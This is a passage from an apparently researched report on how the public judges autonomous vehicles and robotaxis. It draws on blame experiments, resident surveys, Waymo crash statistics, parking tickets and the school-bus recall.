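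When the manoeuvre was legal, readers blamed the machine more than the human in emergencies, such as a pedestrian or a deer in the road, but not in slower situations, such as overtaking a cyclist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect a computer to react faster and more precisely than a person, and so judge it more harshly when a quick manoeuvre goes wrong. When the manoeuvre was illegal, readers blamed the machine more whether or not the situation was urgent. The researchers suggest that people were then judging whether the machine should have made the manoeuvre at all, rather than how well it carried it out.

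In the third experiment, people also blamed the machine slightly more than the human for obeying the law, which makes this explanation less convincing. If people blame machines more for breaking the law because they expect them to follow rules, they should blame them less for obeying it. Perhaps people are a little harsher on machines whatever they do.

The difference in trust is much larger, but the manoeuvres probably explain little of it. Readers' trust in the stories' autonomous system was closely related to their prior opinion of self-driving technology. The experiments did not measure how much people trusted the human driver beforehand, so trust in the machine may have been two points lower from the start.

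Readers of the autonomous versions also rated their general trust in self-driving vehicles, and how likely they would be to use one, before and after the nine stories. After the legal manoeuvres, average trust rose from 3.80 to 4.69, but the rise was significant only among people who had read about near misses. Willingness to use a self-driving car did not change significantly. After the illegal manoeuvres, trust did not change overall, but willingness fell from 3.76 to 3.24 because it dropped among people who had read about collisions. When the car stayed in its lane, trust and willingness both rose after good outcomes, and willingness fell after bad ones.

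Oddly, participants trusted self-driving cars more after reading about nine near misses in a row. This may be because each story also described what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently, which was worse than the actual outcome in the near-miss versions and better in the collision versions. Participants who read about a good outcome therefore also learned that the manoeuvre had been the right choice, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. They may well be right, but participants also had some reason to think the decision itself was good or bad.

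A bystander would know much less than these readers, who saw the danger that prompted the manoeuvre, the relevant passage of the Highway Code and an assurance about the driver's record, and had half a minute for each part of the story. A bystander might see only a car lurch across two white lines, and might be frightened, unlike someone reading at home. Blame and trust were each rated with a single question, and the measures of acceptance covered the technology in general and using it, but not having it on one's street.

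Comparisons between the experiments also need caution. Blame after a collision was about 1.6 points higher for illegal manoeuvres than for legal ones, but different people took part at different times. Some of the bad outcomes in the third experiment were only traffic jams, so its lower blame scores do not show that people prefer a car that stays in its lane.

### Incompetence or bad intent

A machine may break a rule because it failed to notice the rule or because someone designed it to. Researchers who study trust in robots call a failure of skill a performance violation, and a breach of honesty or duty a moral violation. Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people also treats ability and integrity as separate reasons to trust someone, so a colleague who invents a figure gives a different reason for distrust than one who gets it wrong by mistake.

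In *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?* (2024), Rezaei Khavas and colleagues had 100 people play an online search game with a robot partner that either performed poorly or violated their moral trust. The moral violation damaged trust more than poor performance did, even though the consequences were equally bad.

People in the game could tell which kind of failure they were dealing with, but people on the street often can't. A robotaxi that drives through a red light looks the same whether its cameras missed the light or the company chose to let it run some red lights. A witness who knew the cameras had missed it would learn something about how well the car detects traffic lights, while one who knew the company had allowed it might reasonably wonder what other violations the company allows.

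None of the driving studies asked people which explanation they had in mind. Zhang and colleagues inferred a similar distinction from blame scores, with people judging legal manoeuvres on skill and illegal ones on whether they were justified. The German virtual-reality study offers a small clue. Seven of its 30 participants said the car's objections to stopping illegally had increased their trust. One was impressed that "it correctly recognized the traffic situation", which concerns skill. Another liked that it kept people from acting unlawfully, which is closer to a moral judgement. Four others trusted the car less, including some who disliked a machine that would not do as they said.

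Any bad intent would presumably belong to the people behind the machine. Tanibe describes an earlier survey on self-driving crashes in which respondents who saw the AI as a cause also tended to hold the user and manufacturer responsible, rather than excusing the company because the machine was autonomous.

People may also generalise from one car to the whole fleet. In surveys by Tennant and colleagues, 69% of British respondents and 56% of US respondents wanted a regulator to be able to ban all self-driving vehicles of the same type after a collision, until an investigation was complete. Zhang and colleagues worry that people over-generalise in this way. But cars that run the same software, unlike human drivers, probably share the same faults, so it is reasonable to suspect the whole fleet of a fault seen in one car. It is less reasonable to assume that the fleet is bad at everything else.

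### Literal obedience or careful rule-bending

Zhang and colleagues argue that driverless cars should sometimes bend the rules and, in rare cases, break them. Traffic law is often deliberately vague and cannot cover every situation. If a branch blocks a lane marked with solid lines, a car programmed never to cross them holds up everyone behind it. Human drivers already make exceptions, and a car with better sensors and faster calculation could in principle make them more safely.

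They also mention a Waymo car in Phoenix that brought traffic to a halt in 2023 when it did not follow a police officer's signal to detour around a parade. This case supports their argument less than it appears to, because drivers must obey an officer who is directing traffic. The car was failing to follow the law, possibly because it could not read the officer's hand signals, rather than following it too literally.

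The case for literal obedience is partly about who decides when a rule can be broken. Tanibe points out that drivers often cannot explain why they break a rule in one situation and not in another, so engineers could not simply write that judgement down as a set of conditions. A machine would have to learn it from records of how people drive. But common driving habits are not always careful ones. In the British survey, 85% of cyclists said that drivers often pass too close to them on residential streets like the one pictured, and 86% of drivers said the same about other drivers. A car that learned from typical overtaking would also learn to pass cyclists too closely.

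A machine that follows rules literally is also easier for outsiders to check. If a car is never supposed to cross a solid line, anyone who sees it cross one has seen a fault. If it may cross when its software calculates that this is safe, a witness who doesn't know the calculation cannot tell a sensible exception from a mistake. So discretion might improve the driving while making visible rule-following less useful as evidence that the car is working properly.

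Strict obedience can do harm, however, and people do not always admire it. Tanibe cites an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which a runaway trolley would kill four people unless someone diverted it, killing one person instead. People judged a human more harshly for diverting it, but judged a robot more harshly for doing nothing. The scenario is far from everyday driving, but it suggests that people don't want a machine to follow a simple prohibition regardless of the consequences.

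Legislators could also write the exceptions into law. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Koopman and others for a "Digital Highway Code", which would tell automated vehicles how to behave in exceptional circumstances and could let them legally cross a solid line for an ambulance. Nobody knows yet whether the public would see this as obedience or as a special privilege for machines, and 86% of people in both countries wanted the same rules for everyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an illegal manoeuvre should have to meet stricter conditions of necessity and safety than an unusual legal one.

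The case for letting machines break rules is strongest in emergencies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who read about near misses blamed the driver less when a sudden danger had forced the manoeuvre than when the driver could have waited. The case is much weaker for convenience, such as speeding to keep up with traffic, which even the drivers in Tanibe's survey only mildly supported. Companies may still be tempted to allow it, and Waymo has already made its cars drive more assertively.

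Narrow exceptions would preserve much of what makes literal obedience useful to bystanders, as long as the conditions were public and easy to see. Someone who saw a driverless car cross a solid line could recognise the exception if an ambulance was behind it, or report a fault if the road was empty.

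## Robotaxis: what surveys of residents show

Pollsters surveyed Americans about robotaxis many times in 2026, but treated respondents mostly as possible passengers. Reports on the polls often fail to distinguish whether people have seen the cars, have ridden in one, believe the cars obey traffic rules, or want them allowed. A resident might see robotaxis every day, believe they keep to the speed limit, and still want them banned because they take work from taxi drivers.

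Two national surveys asked people for their views as pedestrians. One was the Transportation Heartbeat of America, reported in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*. The other was YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), which also covered drivers and passengers. The Pew Research Center asked only about riding, according to Bishop's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). A Los Angeles County survey, described in USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines*, and a Denver poll, covered in Axios' *Poll* (2026), also asked about riding. The San Francisco Chronicle asked voters for their overall opinion, and the trade magazine Mass Transit republished its report. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a consumer survey, asked about legality. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* gives its results but not its exact wording.

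| Survey | Sample and dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Heartbeat, from Batur and Pendyala | 8,567 US adults, February–March 2026 | How comfortable would you feel "walking or biking near an AV"? | 22% somewhat or very comfortable |
| YouGov | 1,112 US adult citizens, 1–5 May 2026 | Which is "currently safer to encounter as a pedestrian crossing a street at a crosswalk"? | Car driven by an average person 61%, driverless car 11%, no difference 12% |
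| YouGov | Same | Support or oppose allowing driverless taxis in your city or town? | 31% support, 51% oppose |
| San Francisco Chronicle, from Mass Transit | 1,077 registered voters, 2026 | Are self-driving cars "a good thing"? | 42% good, 18% bad, 39% mixed |
| Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, from Kothari | Over 3,000 US consumers, published January 2026 | Should robotaxis be legal? | 52% yes in Waymo's service areas, 34% elsewhere |
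| Pew, from Bishop | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| USC Schaeffer Center | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, 20 February–10 May 2026 | How safe from accidents do you feel using autonomous vehicles? | 9% safe or very safe |
| Colorado Polling Institute, from Axios | 400 likely Denver voters, 11–15 August 2026 | How likely are you to ride in an autonomous taxi? | 58% unlikely, 32% likely, 10% already had |

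### Answers from people on foot

In the YouGov poll, 27% said they would feel safe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 65% in a city without them. Most respondents probably had little experience with driverless cars, since only 19% said driverless taxis were available where they lived and another 22% were unsure.

People also answered almost the same way whether they imagined riding in a self-driving car or being near one. In that poll, 29% would feel safe as a passenger and 27% as a pedestrian. In the Heartbeat survey, 22% would be comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, 24.5% driving alongside one and 24.7% riding alone in one. These answers seem to reflect a general feeling about the technology. If they were based on how the cars yield at crossings, they would probably differ more, because yielding matters much more to pedestrians than to passengers.

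Some of the other 78% in the Heartbeat figure presumably chose the middle of the five-point scale, so not all of them were uncomfortable. About one in five respondents also said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. This is the survey item closest to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, since crossing makes a person vulnerable. But people's answers may be a poor guide to what they do, since most pedestrians in the hidden-driver studies simply walked in front of the car.

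### Approval and its conditions

In YouGov's sample, 31% supported allowing driverless taxis locally, but only 23% thought a driverless car was at least as safe as an average driver at a crosswalk. So at least 8% of the sample supported the taxis even though they thought driverless cars were less safe than an average driver there, or were unsure.

The answer options also affect the results a lot. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) found 67% support in San Francisco in July 2025, far above the 42% in the Chronicle's later poll. GrowSF, a local political advocacy group, asked 802 voters whether they supported or opposed letting driverless vehicles operate and carry passengers. The Chronicle asked whether the cars were a good thing and recorded mixed feelings as an answer, which 39% gave. Someone with mixed feelings might well support letting the cars operate, so the difference between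 the two results isn't evidence that approval fell.

Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, told the Chronicle he would be in the mixed group. He listed strict adherence to the speed limit among the cars' advantages and a tendency to park in bike lanes among their disadvantages. A single question about whether the cars obey the rules would not capture this combination either.

Opinions in the Chronicle poll differed widely by political outlook. Among progressives, 25% thought the cars were a good thing and 30% a bad thing, compared with 54% and 10% among moderates. Both groups share the streets with the same cars, so differences in how the cars drive probably don't explain much of the gap, though the groups may notice different things.

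Some objections to robotaxis have nothing to do with driving, so seeing the cars obey traffic rules does not address them. 10News' *UCSD study* reports on an analysis of answers from 4,631 US adults, of whom about 85% expected driverless cars to cost jobs and 46% expected them to widen the income gap. Groups who knew more about the technology were more willing to ride, but also more likely to expect these harms.

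Support can also be conditional. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that people in Toronto would let Waymo test its cars only with a human driver behind the wheel. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners were also uncomfortable, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, but they tended to expect such cars to become as safe as human-driven ones one day. Their discomfort may be about the cars as they are now, and better evidence could change it.

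### Riders are more comfortable but still want oversight

About 7% of adults in the Heartbeat survey had ridden in a self-driving car. These riders were roughly three times as likely as other adults to feel comfortable walking or cycling near one, and about three times as likely to say they would cross in front of one. Overall, 22% of adults felt comfortable walking or cycling near one, which, combined with the threefold ratio, implies about 58% of riders and 19% of non-riders. Pew found an even wider gap in comfort with riding in self-driving cars, with 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders extremely or very comfortable.

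However, riders did not want less control over the technology than non-riders did. Three in four Heartbeat respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and riders were as likely to think so as non-riders. Riders were also as likely to want people to be able to take manual control when something goes wrong. It is easy to agree that communities should have a say, so the question might miss real differences in how much oversight people want. But other polls also found both approval and a wish for regulation. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reported that Texans backed self-driving vehicles and wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. In YouGov's May poll, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less.

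One explanation, which the surveys included no questions about, is that people feel comfortable partly because they assume somebody is checking the cars. If so, a city that dropped the checks because riders were enthusiastic would remove part of the reason for their enthusiasm.

### Liking the company and considering a ride

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 Waymo's Impression score fell while its Consideration score rose faster. YouGov uses Impression to track positive or negative sentiment towards a brand. Consideration is about whether people would think of using it.

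The two scores could have diverged because different people's views changed, or because the same people contributed to both trends. National trends alone can't distinguish between these explanations. When Waymo opens in a new city, residents gain a reason to consider a ride, while people elsewhere may know the company mainly from news of its mishaps. But the same person could also take a Waymo home at night and resent the empty ones that block the street in the morning.

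Impression is closer than Consideration to a bystander's view, because people can have an opinion of Waymo without wanting a ride. It is still a poor measure of how they judge the driving, since someone may dislike Waymo because Alphabet owns it. Consideration depends heavily on price and convenience. When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults which taxi they would choose if price and convenience were equal, 78% chose one with a human driver. A rise in Consideration is therefore weak evidence that pedestrians have become more willing to share the road.

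National enthusiasm for driverless cars rose. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 26% of respondents were very or somewhat enthusiastic in March 2025. The figure was 25% in YouGov's September 2025 poll of the same name and 32% in May 2026. The rise from September is a little larger than sampling error would usually produce. Each poll used a separate sample, so the polls cannot show who became more enthusiastic or why.

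### Why exposure may not be the cause

Approval is higher where robotaxis operate. In the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, the gap was 18 points on whether they should be legal, which Kothari called "a classic case of seeing is believing". JD Power, a market research company, found a similar gap in 2024, and its figures are more useful here because they exclude riders. Among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 34% of those in cities with robotaxis were confident in the technology, compared with 20% in the general population. This is about as close as the national research comes to measuring how exposure affects bystanders, though "confidence" could mean many things.

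These gaps do not show that seeing the cars changed anyone's mind, because people who ride early differ from those who don't. In the Heartbeat survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65. People with graduate degrees were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable as those with no more than a high school education, roughly the same ratio as between riders and non-riders. Batur and Pendyala call riding the strongest predictor of comfort, but percentages broken down by one characteristic at a time cannot separate the effect of riding from existing differences between riders and non-riders.

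In the Denver poll, taken just before Waymo opened there, 32% of voters thought they were likely to ride and 58% thought they were not. If everyone did as they predicted and the rides changed nobody's opinion, a poll a year later would still find riders much more comfortable than non-riders, because the people who chose to ride were already more comfortable.

Companies also choose which cities they operate in. Batur and Pendyala note that commercial services are concentrated in the West and in higher-income urban markets. In YouGov's May poll, 39% of people in the West were enthusiastic about driverless cars, against 25% in the Northeast. Among people with family incomes above $100,000 it was 44%, against 26% of those below $50,000. That income gap is 18 points, the same size as the gap on legality. The questions were different, so the income gap doesn't account for the gap on legality, but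 differences between residents of Waymo's cities and other people could plausibly produce much of it. Operators also need permission from state and local governments, which probably give it more readily where voters already like the idea.

Even if exposure does raise approval, rule-following may not be the reason. People often get used to things they see every day, and many find the service useful. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women felt safe from harassment or crime in a driverless ride-hailing car, compared with 13% in one with a driver. That is a good reason for a woman to support robotaxis, but it has to do with the absence of a driver rather than how the car behaves at a crossing.

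Exposure to robotaxis does not always make people confident in them either. Waymo operates in Los Angeles, but residents there rated autonomous vehicles as the least safe form of transport for accidents. In the survey, 9% felt safe from accidents in autonomous vehicles and 12% in an Uber or Lyft, a difference that was not statistically significant. The question was about passengers' safety, and the researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or other drivers.

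### San Francisco before and after

Comparing one city with itself over time removes the problem of which cities companies choose. GrowSF asked San Francisco voters the same question twice, through the same polling firm:

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters interviewed | 458 | 802 |
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Support in total | 44% | 67% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |
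| Oppose in total | 51% | 29% |

The change is far too large to be sampling error. The margin of error was about five points in the first poll, according to GrowSF's *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023), and 3.5 points in the second. Opinion in the city changed, or at least the mix of people who answered did. Because the polls interviewed different voters each time, they cannot show whether the new supporters had ridden in robotaxis, only passed them on the street, or done neither.

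GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) credits the growth in support to the company's safety record and people's habit of getting used to new technology. Both explanations are plausible, but over the same two years Waymo also carried many more passengers, and its rival Cruise, whose incidents GrowSF blames for some of the earlier scepticism, closed its robotaxi business. Without a comparison city where the cars had not spread, it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

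Supporters' stated reasons are slightly more informative. GrowSF asked 539 supporters to explain their view in a few words. The most common answer, from 30%, was that the cars were safer than human driving. Another 18% mentioned dependable or efficient service, 16% said the cars were safer than ride-shares, 12% called them the way of the future and 9% mentioned convenience. Someone who says the cars are safer may have watched them stop for pedestrians, but may just as easily have read Waymo's crash statistics or felt safe during a ride. People also don't always know why they changed their minds.

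A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would do better, but none of the robotaxi results above come from one. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) recommends this kind of research. Its own survey of more than 18,000 people in 17 countries was conducted only once and concerned cars that drive themselves in some conditions but need a driver ready to take over. Pew and the Los Angeles researchers both recruit from standing panels, so they could interview the same people again as robotaxis spread. JD Power's 2026 *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* separates riders from observers in six cities, but the company sells the results to clients.

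### Pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh

An older survey reflects bystanders' experience much more closely. Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with staff behind the wheel. BikePGH, a local cycling and walking group, then asked people what it was like to share the road with the cars. Its *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) drew on 1,119 responses, and its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) drew on 795.

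Respondents felt slightly safer around the self-driving cars than around human drivers both times, the reverse of the national result on crosswalks in 2026. Their comments in 2017 suggest this was because the cars obeyed traffic law. Many noticed that the cars kept to the speed limit, used turn signals and stayed out of the crosswalk at red lights. Some thought a single car doing the speed limit calmed the traffic behind it. This behavior stood out because respondents often felt threatened by aggressive drivers.

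Respondents also reported cars breaking rules. Several pedestrians said a car had not stopped while they waited at a crosswalk, and cyclists described cars passing closer than the four feet that Pennsylvania law requires. One cyclist believed a car's mirror had hit them. Others were uneasy even when nothing went wrong, because there was no driver's face to read. One person found a very cautious car less predictable than the aggressive drivers they were used to.

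Self-driving cars sometimes caused problems by obeying the law. In a "Pittsburgh left", an oncoming driver lets a car turn left in front of them as the light changes. One respondent was riding in a self-driving car that would not make this turn, even though the oncoming driver was waving it through and refused to go first. The person behind the wheel eventually took over.

BikePGH's 2017 survey provided only thin evidence for its conclusion that people with more experience of self-driving cars were more likely to accept them. Among the general public, 16% of those who had cycled near the cars disapproved of using Pittsburgh as a test site, compared with 20% of those who had not. Among the group's own donor-members, about 10% disapproved whether or not they had cycled near the cars.

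The 2019 survey is a better test, and the effect looks small. The share of respondents who had met a self-driving car while cycling rose from 35% to 53%, and while walking from 46% to 61%. Yet the share of cyclists who felt safe around the cars rose only from just under 60% to 61.4%, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bike Pittsburgh survey* (2019). Comments became calmer. Many people called their encounters "unremarkable", and there were far fewer complaints about close passing.

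Bad news about self-driving cars may have offset some of the benefit of good encounters with them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona, and 37% of respondents said this had worsened their opinion of sharing the road with self-driving cars. Many blamed Uber and its handling of the death more than the technology.

Neither survey is representative of Pittsburgh residents. BikePGH recruited respondents through its email list, website and local news stories, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, the public listing for the data. Nearly half of the 2019 respondents were BikePGH members. The two surveys also sampled different people, so a small change between them may reflect who replied rather than a change in opinion.

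Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed the data and found that people who knew more about the technology rated the cars safer. Among car owners, those extremely familiar with it gave an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those not at all familiar. Bedekar recommends more public education, but the link may arise partly because people who like a technology tend to read about it. Bedekar attributes the data to a 2021 survey by the city's transport department, but the public listing credits BikePGH, and the 787 people in Bedekar's table of ratings by age closely match the group's 2019 survey.

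### Whether seeing rules kept changes opinion

None of these surveys shows whether seeing robotaxis follow the rules makes people more accepting of them. The Pittsburgh comments show that bystanders notice rule-following and often like it, but BikePGH did not measure whether people who saw the cars obey the law became more accepting than those who did not. The large national polls didn't ask people what they had seen the cars do. The closest item in YouGov's list of possible disadvantages of driverless taxis was "overly cautious driving", which 13% selected.

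The story experiments with British readers varied whether a car broke the law, but the readers only imagined the car. To test the effect on residents, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after robotaxis arrive, and ask separately whether they had seen one, ridden in one, or watched one keep or break a rule. Even then, people who already liked the cars might be quicker to notice good behaviour. A company could help by introducing a visible change, such as braking earlier for people waiting to cross, in some neighbourhoods before others. If acceptance rose first among non-riders in those neighbourhoods, and the service was otherwise the same, the earlier braking would be the most likely reason.

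## Robotaxi violations, crash records and enforcement

Per mile, Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But in 2025 and 2026 they received thousands of parking tickets, drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Residents see these violations in person or on video, but they don't see the crash rate.

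### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas.

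| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same miles would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 65 that injured a cyclist, while its cars had 7 and 9. Waymo's total collision rate in California, 6.0 per million miles, is much higher than its rate of injury crashes because most collisions injure nobody. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

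Waymo adjusts the human crash rates in two ways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two human rates are not corrected for unreported crashes, so they may be too low, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

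Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own crash rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the gap between the percentages comes from the human rates, which are 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Some of the difference between the human rates may come from how fully people report crashes, which Waymo acknowledges can vary from place to place.

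The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58. Assuming the human crash rate is right, a standard calculation for rare events puts the likely reduction between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

The comparison group is everyone who drives in those areas, including drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars. Waymo chose it to measure how its service changes the existing level of danger, which is a reasonable aim, but a crash rate below this average does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its cars' collision avoidance with a model of such a driver, but it can't compare crash rates because nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover.

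The human figures also leave out freeways, so the comparison is little evidence of how safely Waymos drive there. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo may have contributed, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter read about 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV driver who had just entered a freeway tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison would exclude this crash if neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

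### Outside checks on the crash figures

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using federal reports for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that its researchers first deleted hundreds of redundant records. They also removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there was no real crash. This cleaning cut about a quarter of the reported crashes. They then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, since the human figures include only crashes reported to the police.

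Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot. The Drive reported that the result mostly held in individual cities. Waymo's own figure is an 82% reduction, perhaps because the institute's covers less serious crashes. The institute has some ties to Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, and they still found a much lower crash rate for Waymo.

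Outsiders could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo voluntarily shares its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports the institute's complaint that other companies do not share their mileage. Pedestrians therefore have little besides visible behavior by which to judge the safety of those companies' robotaxis.

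Quartz (2026) mentions three other limits: the cars drive only on roads that the company has mapped in advance, severe crashes are too rare to yield large counts, and much of the data comes from Waymo. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

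The choice of comparison group has also caused a dispute in New York. A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles but a much higher rate of crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim about serious crashes is wrong. Professional drivers are a sensible comparison group, since robotaxis compete with them directly. But Waymo's whole record contains about three serious crashes, so one or two more or fewer would change its rate a great deal, making any ranking against another careful fleet unreliable.

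### Assertive driving and parking tickets

In 2025 Waymo gave its cars a driving style it called "confidently assertive", arguing that hesitant cars hold up traffic and confuse nearby drivers. San Franciscans used to timid robotaxis now saw cars pull away briskly when the light turned green, and some described the cars making illegal U-turns.

Police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw one of these U-turns in September 2025. They stopped the car and found no driver to ticket. They reported the turn to Waymo and wrote on Facebook that their citation books had no box for "robot". Hundreds of people commented, many of them angry that the company had escaped a penalty. Their complaint was partly about fairness, since a human driver would probably have been fined for the same turn. This fits the British and US surveys in which most people wanted one set of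 rules for everyone.

An assertive driving style also makes a robotaxi's mistakes harder to recognise, as discretion generally does. Waymo did not announce that it would allow illegal turns, but someone who sees a robotaxi make one has no list of the manoeuvres the company does allow, so they cannot easily tell whether the turn was a mistake.

Parking tickets are easier to issue because they go to the vehicle's owner, not a driver. San Francisco issued Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024 and 8,309 between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or about 15 a day in the later period. The fleet also grew, so the increase does not show that each car parked worse.

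The total number of tickets is a poor guide to how much the cars bother people, because every ticket counts the same. A robotaxi that misses a street-cleaning deadline inconveniences a sweeper, while one that waits in a bike lane pushes cyclists into traffic and one that stops across a kerb ramp can trap someone in a wheelchair. The tickets are also weak evidence about crashes. They may instead reflect how Waymo weighs a modest fine against the cost of sending an empty car further away to park, which depends more on the company's integrity than on its engineering.

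### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on.

Waymo's later recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. Software dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. It was following a courtesy rule when a stricter rule required it to stay still. The car had clearly signalled to a child at the kerb that it was giving way, which made the restart more dangerous.

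Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had folded back. The company's own monitoring detected this, and nobody issued a ticket. According to *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025), an Atlanta television station broadcast a video that month of a Waymo passing a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It reasoned that there had probably been other similar cases, because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

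Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and filed the recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The violations continued. Austin's school district documented 19 and schools in Atlanta another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo was asked to stop operating at certain times in a letter that listed the 19 Austin incidents, and NHTSA later wrote to ask whether it had done so or planned to.

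The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed one violation from video. Its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the clear morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

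Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A parent watching from the pavement would have seen the robotaxi behave better than the other vehicles at first and then pass the bus too. The parent could not have known that a person hundreds of miles away had given it the wrong answer. This failure differed from the one in the recall, although the two would have looked much the same from the street.

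On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

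Violations per mile could have fallen sharply after the fix even though most incidents came later, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since then is much longer and includes more cars. Still, the recall was not proof that the problem was solved. Waymo had told the regulator that the update addressed it, but the cars kept passing buses.

### Closed freeway lanes

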